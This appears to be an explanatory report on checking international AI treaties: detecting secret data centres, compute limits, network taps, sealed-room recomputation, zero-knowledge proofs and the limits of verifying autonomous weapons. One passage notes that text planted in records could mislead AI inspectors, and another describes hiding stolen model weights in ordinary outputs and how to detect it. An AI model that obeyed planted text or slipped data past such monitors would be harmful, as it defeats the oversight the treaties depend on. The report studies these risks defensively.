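| Financial intelligence | Large payments for hardware | None, though banks must cooperate | Disguised ownership |
| Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips | The suspected state's | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory can make, and of what kind | The host state's | Past production |
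| AI developer inspections | Unauthorised code and training | The suspected state's | Secret work elsewhere |
| Chip location tracking | Where a chip is | Chip-making countries' | Tampering, and older chips without it |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | Chip-making countries' | Tampering, and older chips without it |

The line between methods that need a state's consent and those that don't is less clear in practice. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state could stop its employees from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular interviews with staff, but these need the state's permission. As a precedent for rewarding informants, they cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded $83 million to three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. An engineer who reported a secret military project would risk prison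 or worse, and a reward would be less useful to someone who couldn't leave the country.

Each method supplies a different kind of evidence, so one can fill gaps left by another. For example, customs data might show that a region has imported 10,000 more chips than its declared sites hold. Electricity records could then narrow the search to thirty buildings, and satellite pictures could show new cooling equipment beside one of them. This evidence would not prove a violation, but inspectors would know where to go, and Scher and colleagues say that a data centre is unmistakable from inside.

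*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. Three use devices: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A device provides evidence only about the hardware it monitors, so the human layers matter most when nobody has declared the site. They are also the closest to ready, though Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement.

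Combining detection methods helps a good deal if they fail for different reasons. Four independent methods that each have a 30% chance of finding a site in a given year have a 76% combined chance of finding it. But a smaller site needs fewer staff, less electricity, fewer chips and less cooling, so all four methods become less likely to find it. If each chance falls to 10%, the combined chance is only 34%.

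### How small a site outsiders can find

Large data centres are conspicuous mainly because of their cooling equipment. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts at Epoch AI searched satellite pictures, noticed freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. However, they already knew which county to search, and Amazon wasn't hiding anything.

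Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and has cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000, the equipment could belong to a hospital or hotel, and with 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside. They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 or more if nobody is concealing them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state is hiding its chips, they can't rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

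The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin and comes largely from one public test of software that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. The software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better. Scher and colleagues independently give a similar range. They expect sites of 10,000 to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100.

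Undeclared computing power is also hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock.

The success of challenge inspections therefore depends on the information used to choose the sites. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that could each hold a secret cluster, and one does. If inspectors used all twenty challenge inspections in the MIRI draft on buildings chosen at random, they would have a 1% chance of finding it. If intelligence had cut the list to forty buildings, still including the right one, the chance would be 50%.

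### How long a forbidden run takes

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared. Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A site with 1,000 of them would reach the ban after

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

With 16 chips it would take about five years.

The 1,000 chips would need about 1.4 MW, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts and a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a slightly lower estimate of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 MW per thousand. The AI data centre that uses the most power, of those Epoch AI knows of, is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment draws 1,037 MW, and cooling and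 other overheads typically add 20–50%. A site that could break the limit in a month therefore uses about a thousandth as much power as the New Carlisle site.

The assumption about speed makes a bigger difference. A speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second is about 40% of an H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which is 989 trillion. The rated speed doubles with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half that higher speed, so they expect 16 chips to reach the ban's threshold in two years instead of five. Developers already train some models with 8-bit numbers, so a cautious verifier would plan for the shorter times.

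| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 hours | Very probably |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 1.2 days | Usually, unless a state hides it |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 140 kW | 9.5 months | 4 months | Probably not from outside |
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | 2 years | Almost certainly not from outside |

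Sites with 100 to 1,000 chips are difficult because they can exceed the limit within a year, yet satellites and electricity records probably won't reveal them. A government can find many of them in its own country by demanding sales records and questioning technicians. This works if a company or university owns the secret site, but not if the government does. Even the search for privately owned sites could be slow. The appendix to the MIRI draft projects that the smallest clusters will take until the second year to register, well past the draft's 120-day deadline.

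### The same model for less

If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, a run that now takes 10^24 FLOP will take only 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in three years. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could complete that run in about 67 days. Clusters that MIRI's draft leaves undeclared could then train the kind of model it is meant to prevent.

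The rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of between twofold and sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly with earlier ones of similar ability and finds savings of between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because so few models are suitable.

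| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 226 days |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 8 days |
| Tenfold | 10^21 FLOP | 2 days |

Algorithmic progress may also be too uneven for a single yearly rate to describe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a secret project with few chips might gain less than the table suggests. The paper also attributes most of the measured gain to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another change of that size could make a limit obsolete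 before the parties had time to meet.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt also improves about 1.6-fold a year. With the compute required falling threefold each year, a 29-day run that now needs 1.4 MW would need about 13 kW after three years, roughly what ten American homes use.

Governments could lower the limit every year, but then they would have to find ever smaller sites. The MIRI draft would restrict research to slow the erosion. Governments could also start with a higher limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s almost eight years. If that limit had to fall threefold each year, it would take a little over six years to reach 10^24. A higher limit is therefore much easier to police, but in the meantime it allows runs a thousand times larger than a 10^24 limit would, which is acceptable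 only if those runs are safe.

### Runs spread over many sites

Limits on the size of a cluster work best if a large run needs its chips in one place. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, and slow connections leave them idle. The MIRI draft therefore treats chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are.

Detecting that smaller data centres are working together is a separate problem. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread their training across smaller ones, and it lists progress in distributed training as one of the core unsolved challenges. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication to make any threshold harder to maintain.

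If slow connections didn't reduce computing speed, about 63 sites with 16 H100s each would match one site with 1,000. If they halved the speed, it would take 125 sites. Sites this small would be almost invisible to satellites, but more sites also mean more staff and more chances for a mistake. If each of 63 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found would be 72%. Finding one might prove little, because anyone is allowed to own 16 chips. Inspectors would have to show that the site was working with others, and records of who bought the chips would probably be more useful for this than a visit.

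### What size would matter, and how much warning it gives

How much a hidden site matters depends partly on what other AI developers are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.6% of that, so it would hardly matter if AI development were unrestricted. If the leading companies had stopped training under a treaty, the cluster could host the most advanced AI project in the world.

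It also depends on how large a run must be to be dangerous. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months at the slower speed, and 1,000 would need almost eight years. The final run is also only part of the computing a project needs. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into research and experiments. If the final run accounts for a quarter of a project's computing, the 10,000-chip project would take a little over three years. A team that copied a known method could run fewer experiments.

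A hidden site could also be useful without training a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it use more compute each time it runs. A limit on training doesn't cover that use of compute. A state with a copy of a strong model could therefore benefit from a cluster too small to train one, although nobody has established how much.

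Developers are meanwhile devoting a larger share of their chips to running models. According to Epoch, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which together could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. In practice they would take longer because they are spread over many data centres. If a state openly broke a treaty like the MIRI draft and turned such a fleet back to training, inspectors would lose access or see the change. Other states would therefore know almost at once, but they might have only days or weeks to react.

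A training run at a secret site takes longer, but others may never be warned of it. If they discover a 10,000-chip project halfway through a final run of 10^26 FLOP, they have almost five months to respond. For a 1,000-chip project halfway through a run of 10^24 FLOP, they have two weeks, which is barely enough time for the inspection procedure in the MIRI draft.

The chance of discovery differs even more. Suppose the 10,000-chip project lasts a little over three years, including experiments, and has a 30% chance of discovery each year. The chance that others find it before it finishes is about 68%. If the 1,000-chip project also spends a quarter of its computing on the final run, it lasts about four months, and a 10% yearly chance of discovery gives only about a 3% chance over the whole project. Suppose also that a state would gain 10 units from cheating and lose 100 if punished. A 68% chance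 of discovery would deter it even if only 15% of discoveries led to punishment, while a 3% chance would not deter it even if every discovery did.

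## Can the work inside a declared data centre be checked?

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but they can't tell from the count what the chips are doing. A site with 100,000 H100s that serves a chatbot could switch to training and exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a day. Its owner would refuse to let a rival government read its code, models or customers' messages. The owner therefore has to show that the work was permitted while revealing almost nothing else about it.

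*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of MIRI, describes how equipment added to existing data centres could be used to check the work done inside them. Cankaya wants experts to point out mistakes in the draft. The paper reports no prototype of the whole system, although researchers have tested some of the parts.

### From the cable to the finding

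Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre that runs an approved chatbot. The AI servers are divided into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.

A network tap on each cable, built with fixed circuits, copies the traffic without interpreting the messages. For each batch of traffic it computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Only the hashes leave the data centre. Each hash is a cryptographic commitment, which means the Americans can't recover the messages from it and China can't change its records without creating a mismatch. China receives the same hashes, stores the original traffic and keeps a list of the jobs that produced it.

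Later, the Americans pick some of the hashes at random. A one-way link carries their choice into a sealed room inside the Chinese data centre. China has to supply the original traffic for those hashes, along with details such as which model and software it used. Computers in the room hash the traffic again. China fails the check if a new hash differs from the stored one, or if China can't produce the record.

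If the hashes match, the computers repeat the work by putting the same questions to the declared model and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. This tests whether the job was what China said it was. Software then checks whether the agreement allowed that job. This is easy if the rule is a list of approved models, and much harder if the rule forbids certain uses, such as fraud. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors for the harder cases but acknowledges that text planted in the records might mislead them.

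The room contains at least three sets of computers. Each government trusts one set, and a third party trusts another. The computers compare conclusions, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If the job was allowed, the Americans might get back only the hashes they asked about, but if it wasn't, the finding could identify the hashes of the suspicious records.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) worked out the taps in more detail, building partly on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in an Oxford report of July 2025. Hashes hide the traffic only if it is hard to guess. The team calculates that a verifier with one specialised chip could identify any sensible text of fewer than seven tokens within a month by hashing all the likely candidates. One remedy they propose is to send out at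 least ten tokens at a time, so that each hash covers more text.

### Devices that only one side trusts

Neither government could safely rely on the other's electronics. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

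The design avoids this problem by letting each side check what the other's devices send out. Suppose the Americans build the tap, and China fears that it will leak secrets. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives China a copy of everything the tap sends. China computes the same hashes from its own records, so it would notice anything extra. The tap might still hide a signal in the timing of the hashes or in the light itself, so a Chinese device receives the hashes and resends them on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the Americans confirm that the device forwarded the hashes unchanged.

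Both sides then need to inspect only simple parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic to sabotage. If they doubt a part, they can replace it and examine the original in a laboratory.

The computers in the sealed room follow the same principle. If the American and Chinese computers reach different conclusions, the disagreement blocks the finding and starts an investigation, so neither government has to accept the other's answer. The fast AI chips that repeat the work don't need to be trustworthy either. A small trusted computer gives them the questions but withholds the recorded answers, so a sabotaged chip can't simply return the expected result.

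All this depends on every connection passing through a tap. Hashes do not protect against a second cable, a hidden radio, or a technician who replaces a device overnight. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and the equipment they touch, sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound, and random inspections of the installed devices. Seals and cameras would help, but Cankaya doubts that, for the foreseeable future, they could stop a very capable state without guards. The guards should come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

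Cankaya thinks keeping hidden communication below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating it. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a short message, such as the answer to a military question, could still get out quickly.

### How many checks are enough

Recomputing everything would take about as much computing power as the original work. A random sample is much cheaper. If a share *p* of the recorded work breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one violation is

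1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the work breaks the rules, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a violation, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At 0.1%, the same 300 checks have only a 26% chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of forbidden work and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, so 3,000 checks work as well for ten billion records as for a million.

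To see which share matters, suppose the owner of a site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, disguises some training as permitted work.

| Share of work that is forbidden | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it | Equivalent number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 | 9.5 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10 | 8 years |

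A verifier that makes 300 checks a day would probably catch the 1% violation on the first day and the 0.1% violation within ten days, more than nine months before the run reached the limit. Even with 100 checks a day, it would probably catch the 0.1% violation in about a month. So sampling is unlikely to be the weakest part of the system.

This arithmetic holds only if checking a forbidden job always exposes it. If a check succeeds only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. An owner could also log a month of training as one job among millions of short chats, and a random draw of jobs would almost never pick it. The verifier could prevent this by sampling jobs in proportion to the computing time each one used.

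The largest assumption is that the records include all the work, because random checks can't find a forbidden job that was never recorded. The owner could run such a job, keep its results inside the isolated group, and release them later through a route the taps don't cover or in a form that looks like permitted output.

A verifier can look for hidden jobs by checking whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might make room for hidden jobs by overstating how much computing its declared jobs required. Verifiers could compare the declared work with the site's electricity use, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that this leaves a lot of uncertainty. A power meter doesn't show what kind of arithmetic a hidden job used, so the same amount of electricity could have powered different amounts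 of computing. A verifier who repeats the declared work can estimate how much power it should have taken, but only roughly, because energy use varies with the chips, their internal software and the cooling.

Verifiers could also fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no space for a hidden job, and then test whether all the data is still there. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. So far, researchers have done only early experiments.

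### What the experiments measured

The tap is the part that most resembles existing equipment. Stock exchanges already record their traffic with similar devices, and Deutsche Börse used 60 of them in Frankfurt. But nobody had built the full version for AI when Cankaya and colleagues published their design in April 2026. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times as much. They expect commercial hardware to handle that rate, and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

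The storage figures are also estimates. In the worst case, the owner of that cluster would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and compressing the records would make storage considerably cheaper.

Recomputation has better experimental evidence behind it, but rounding complicates it. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on how many requests a chip processes together, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers and sometimes a different word in the answer. If a verifier has to tolerate such differences, a dishonest owner can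 hide information in them.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that nearly all of this variation was predictable. On rented Nvidia chips running standard software, repeated runs gave identical results when the setup stayed the same, including the chip type, software, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of the details a verifier needs, usually only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the owner has to log one extra number at each step.

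Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of Nvidia's AI chips. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it exactly reproduced the results of four types of chip for one of the two main components of the model's layers. For the other, more complicated component, it matched all 71 million values in a test on a 4,000-token text. A verifier might therefore be able to check the work without owning any AI chips.

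The program has so far reproduced only models that use all their parameters for every token, whereas most frontier models use only some of them. It has not covered training or chips from other makers. The number of processors it would need is also an estimate. Checking 3,200 typical requests a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many to imitate the rounding. Checking 32,000 requests a day with much longer texts could take 2,750 processors or more.

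A verifier that can't recompute outputs exactly can still limit how much an owner hides. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls a company's server and smuggles out a model by hiding it in ordinary answers. The verifier reruns each answer with the same random seed and measures how likely an honest server was to produce each token. The thief can avoid detection only by choosing among tokens that an honest server could plausibly have produced.

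The paper tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, giving it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

A 200-fold reduction is less reassuring at a very large site, because the site produces far more output in which data can be hidden. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips generating text at full speed could still leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They regard this as by far the largest leak left in their design, and exact recomputation is the main way to close it.

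*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same idea to verifying treaties. The more fully a permitted job accounts for the traffic leaving a data centre, the less of that traffic could carry the results of a forbidden job. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

Verde, a 2025 protocol for outsourced machine learning, resolves cases where two computers give different results for the same job. A referee compares their intermediate results until it finds the first step on which they differ, then repeats only that step. If each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, 20 comparisons are enough for a job with a million steps. Cankaya's draft reports that Verde produced identical outputs on several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers, which AI chips generally process more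 slowly than the shorter numbers developers prefer. The third party in the sealed room matters because Verde works only if at least one of the computers is honest.

### Training is harder to check

Most of these results concern the use of finished models, while the main treaty proposals would limit training. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run a finished one. A verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one isolated group or tap its internal network, which is much faster than the cables leading outside.

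It may be easier to show that no large training run is taking place. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that a data centre can split its work on user requests into separate compartments, but can't split frontier training this way. A verifier could check that the compartments are separate without learning what the chips were doing.

How useful it is to separate chips into compartments depends on the training limit. A compartment of 300 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about 96 days, but would need 26 years to reach 10^26. Separation could therefore support a high limit without any recomputation, while a limit as low as the one in the MIRI draft would require much smaller compartments or further checks.

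Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Such a proof lets an owner show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it, but it is slow to generate. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

That is far too slow to check every request, but checking a sample is more practical. According to Cankaya, 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many chips, assuming the computation needed for each proof keeps growing as it has so far. Existing proofs also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce the chips' rounding.

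*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) extends the idea to training. Before a run, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to specific data, a starting model and a training procedure. During the run, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, and taps record the traffic between machines. The verifier picks a random step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats that step and proves that those numbers follow from the procedure it committed to. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing them all.

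Each proof can also include a running total of the FLOP used, so a developer that exceeded its declared limit could no longer produce a valid proof. This is probably the most useful feature for a treaty that caps training runs.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. In its most useful measurement, making training exactly repeatable slowed a run of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The rest is largely projection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of 2–10% for a $100 million run, whereas Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate of roughly 500,000 times the cost of training for earlier kinds of proof. Peigné-Lefebvre's team thinks a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months if researchers make progress on 13 open problems.

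The riskiest of these is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the model to reduce its errors, at a useful scale. If that fails, the protocol would need a redesign. Making training repeatable may also slow it down much more on large clusters. With current repeatable settings, one common way of dividing a big model between chips loses 64–89% of its communication speed, and the proposed fix doesn't exist yet. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, both of which a treaty would need to cover.

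### Added to the building or built into the chip

Chips could instead do some of the checking, using hardware-enabled guarantees like those behind the mutual veto. A chip with a reliable guarantee could stop a forbidden run, whereas a tap can only help someone discover the violation afterwards.

The two approaches differ mainly in how soon they could be ready and whom the parties have to trust.

| | Taps and sealed rooms | Guarantees built into chips |
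|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Most parts exist, but the complete system is untested | Years of design, testing and manufacture |
| Existing chips | Covered | Mostly left out until owners replace them |
| Cost | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Uncertain, and owners must buy new chips |
| Trust | Each side relies on its own devices and inspects simple shared parts | Both sides must trust the chip's design and manufacture, or combine devices from each side |
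| Physical security | Continuous monitoring and guards | Protection against tampering, probably with inspections |
| Effect on a violation | Exposes it afterwards | Can also block it |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years from specification to use across data centres, while Scher and colleagues cite two to five years for tamper-resistant chip controls. The longer estimate includes certification and installation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are also promoting an alternative. Cankaya wants a system that owners can install within weeks or months, but nobody has shown that the design can meet this requirement.

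Trust is probably the harder problem for chips. A government would have to believe that none of the few companies that make advanced chips had built in a weakness that its rival could exploit. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. A software update couldn't repair a flaw in the circuits. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors on each chip, one from each bloc, which would help with trust but require the blocs to agree on a common design.

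Taps look like the better choice for an agreement in the next few years, because they work with the chips that companies already own. Guarantees built into chips become more attractive if governments start early. The difficulty is the delay before a new device is ready. After that it could spread quickly, because recent sales make up most of the world's stock of chips.

Taps work only after the fact, but this is less of a problem when the violation is large. If a whole data centre switched to training, almost any check would reveal it, so the delay in detection would depend on how often the verifier took samples and how quickly they could be checked in the sealed room. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month, but even hourly checks would leave little time to stop a run of 10^24 FLOP.

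### Telling a fault from a violation

When a calculation repeated in the sealed room gives a different result from the one in the records, the cause may be cheating, a damaged chip, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a single bit. The agreement won't last long if the verifier calls every mismatch a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if the owner can always blame a malfunction.

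In Cankaya's design, an owner who can't supply a record that matches its hash fails the check, whatever the explanation. If the record matches but the recomputation doesn't, the owner may have described the work falsely, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers in the sealed room produce different results from one another, the verifier's own equipment may be faulty. A verifier could also cause such mismatches on purpose, since each one reveals a tiny amount of information. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

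The first step is to repeat the check. If a second recomputation matches the records, the sealed room probably made a mistake the first time. If every computer in the room reaches the same answer and only the records differ, the error happened in the data centre. Statistical tests can then help show what kind of error it was. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that separates harmless rounding differences from signs that the owner used a different model or different settings. Rinberg and colleagues report that, given 300 tokens of output, the test almost perfectly distinguished a normal model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers.

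A verifier may be unable to explain a single mismatch, but can learn more from a pattern. Suppose faults cause one mismatch in every 10,000 checks at any site, and a dishonest site also misreports 0.1% of its work. After 10,000 checks, an honest site will have about one mismatch on average and the dishonest site about eleven. If five mismatches trigger an investigation, the honest site has about a 0.4% chance of being investigated and the dishonest site about a 98% chance. The verifier can also look at where the mismatches occur. Random faults should affect all kinds of jobs, so mismatches concentrated in the largest jobs would be more suspicious.

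This works only if everyone knows how often machines fail when no one is cheating. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a fleet of 200,000 chips would have about 96 a day, so 200 a day would need an explanation. An owner notices interruptions at once, but a chip can also produce a wrong number and keep running. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling these silent errors apart from deliberate changes as an open problem.

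A patient violator could try to stay within the normal fault rate. If it misreported only 0.01% of its work in the example above, it would average two mismatches in 10,000 checks instead of one, and the verifier would need far more checks to tell the difference. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that violation would amount to the work of only about ten chips, but the same rate of misreporting could matter at a much larger site.

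Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before they rely on it, so that they learn which false alarms are typical. He also wants them to agree on a series of steps that reveal more information as suspicion grows. The draft leaves the details open. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that no such procedure can be more reliable than the detector behind it. The reader regarded recording the traffic as an engineering problem but couldn't see what anyone would build to solve attribution. Exact recomputation would solve part of it, because rounding could no longer explain a mismatch. Investigators can examine the remaining explanations, for example by removing the suspect chip and rerunning the same job on it.

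## Can limits on military AI be checked?

A weapon is harder to check than a data centre, which stays in one place, so a verifier can tap its cables and post guards at its doors. A weapon is sent out to fight, and its owner can change how it behaves at any time. Inspectors who open up a drone might find a camera, a processor, a radio and explosives. With those parts, the drone could send pictures to an operator who picks the target, or its own software could pick the target, so the inspectors cannot tell from the parts which mode it will use. Even an army that prefers to keep an operator in charge may want the second mode, because it lets the drone finish an attack after the enemy has jammed the radio.

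Random checks work in a data centre because they test records of work already done, but a verifier inspecting a weapon wants to know what it will do in a future battle. If inspectors read the software on 300 drones and find that every one waits for human approval, that is weak evidence of how the same drones will behave after their next update.

### What made missiles easier

Cold War inspectors also had to tell similar-looking weapons apart. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical from the outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their different warheads, and any trained expert could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers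 can partly trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but not well enough to produce evidence that every expert would accept.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), based on two variables. The first is how easily a verifier can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely the verifier has to look. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets the verifier will see while looking. Agreements are hardest to reach when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded.

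A long-range missile has few civilian uses, and armies keep such missiles at a limited number of bases, so inspectors can count them without seeing much else. Image-recognition software is much harder to check because farmers and carmakers use it too, and an army may run it in drones, vehicles and planning systems. Frontier chips fall in between. Outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing, but most sit in commercial buildings, away from fighting units.

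Autonomous weapons add a difficulty of their own. The inspector has to distinguish a permitted weapon from a forbidden one, and both are military.

Governments haven't fully settled which weapons a ban would cover. In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari argues that the new wording could cover much looser networks. One sensor might find a target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and the next attack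 might use a different set. It might be impossible to say in advance which machines made up the weapon, and then an inspector would not know what to count.

The experts also excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The same missile might therefore count as an autonomous weapon in one attack but not in another.

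### Why the Oxford researchers are pessimistic

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement. They think states can't yet verify rules about data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification "very limited" today and still only "limited" after the same five years.

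They say mobile devices are harder to verify than data centres because of both technical limits and political sensitivity. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference, since their schemes for data centres are meant to work even if armies and intelligence agencies use the chips for secret work. A data centre has room and electricity for verification equipment, but a small drone has little of either, often has to operate without communications, and may destroy itself when it attacks. If a device on board reported the drone's software by radio, the enemy could use the signal to find the drone. If the device only stored the information, the enemy could capture and study it.

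The pessimism of Harack and colleagues applies to detailed rules about how mobile weapons behave. Cruder rules may be easier to check.

### Bans on what an observer can see

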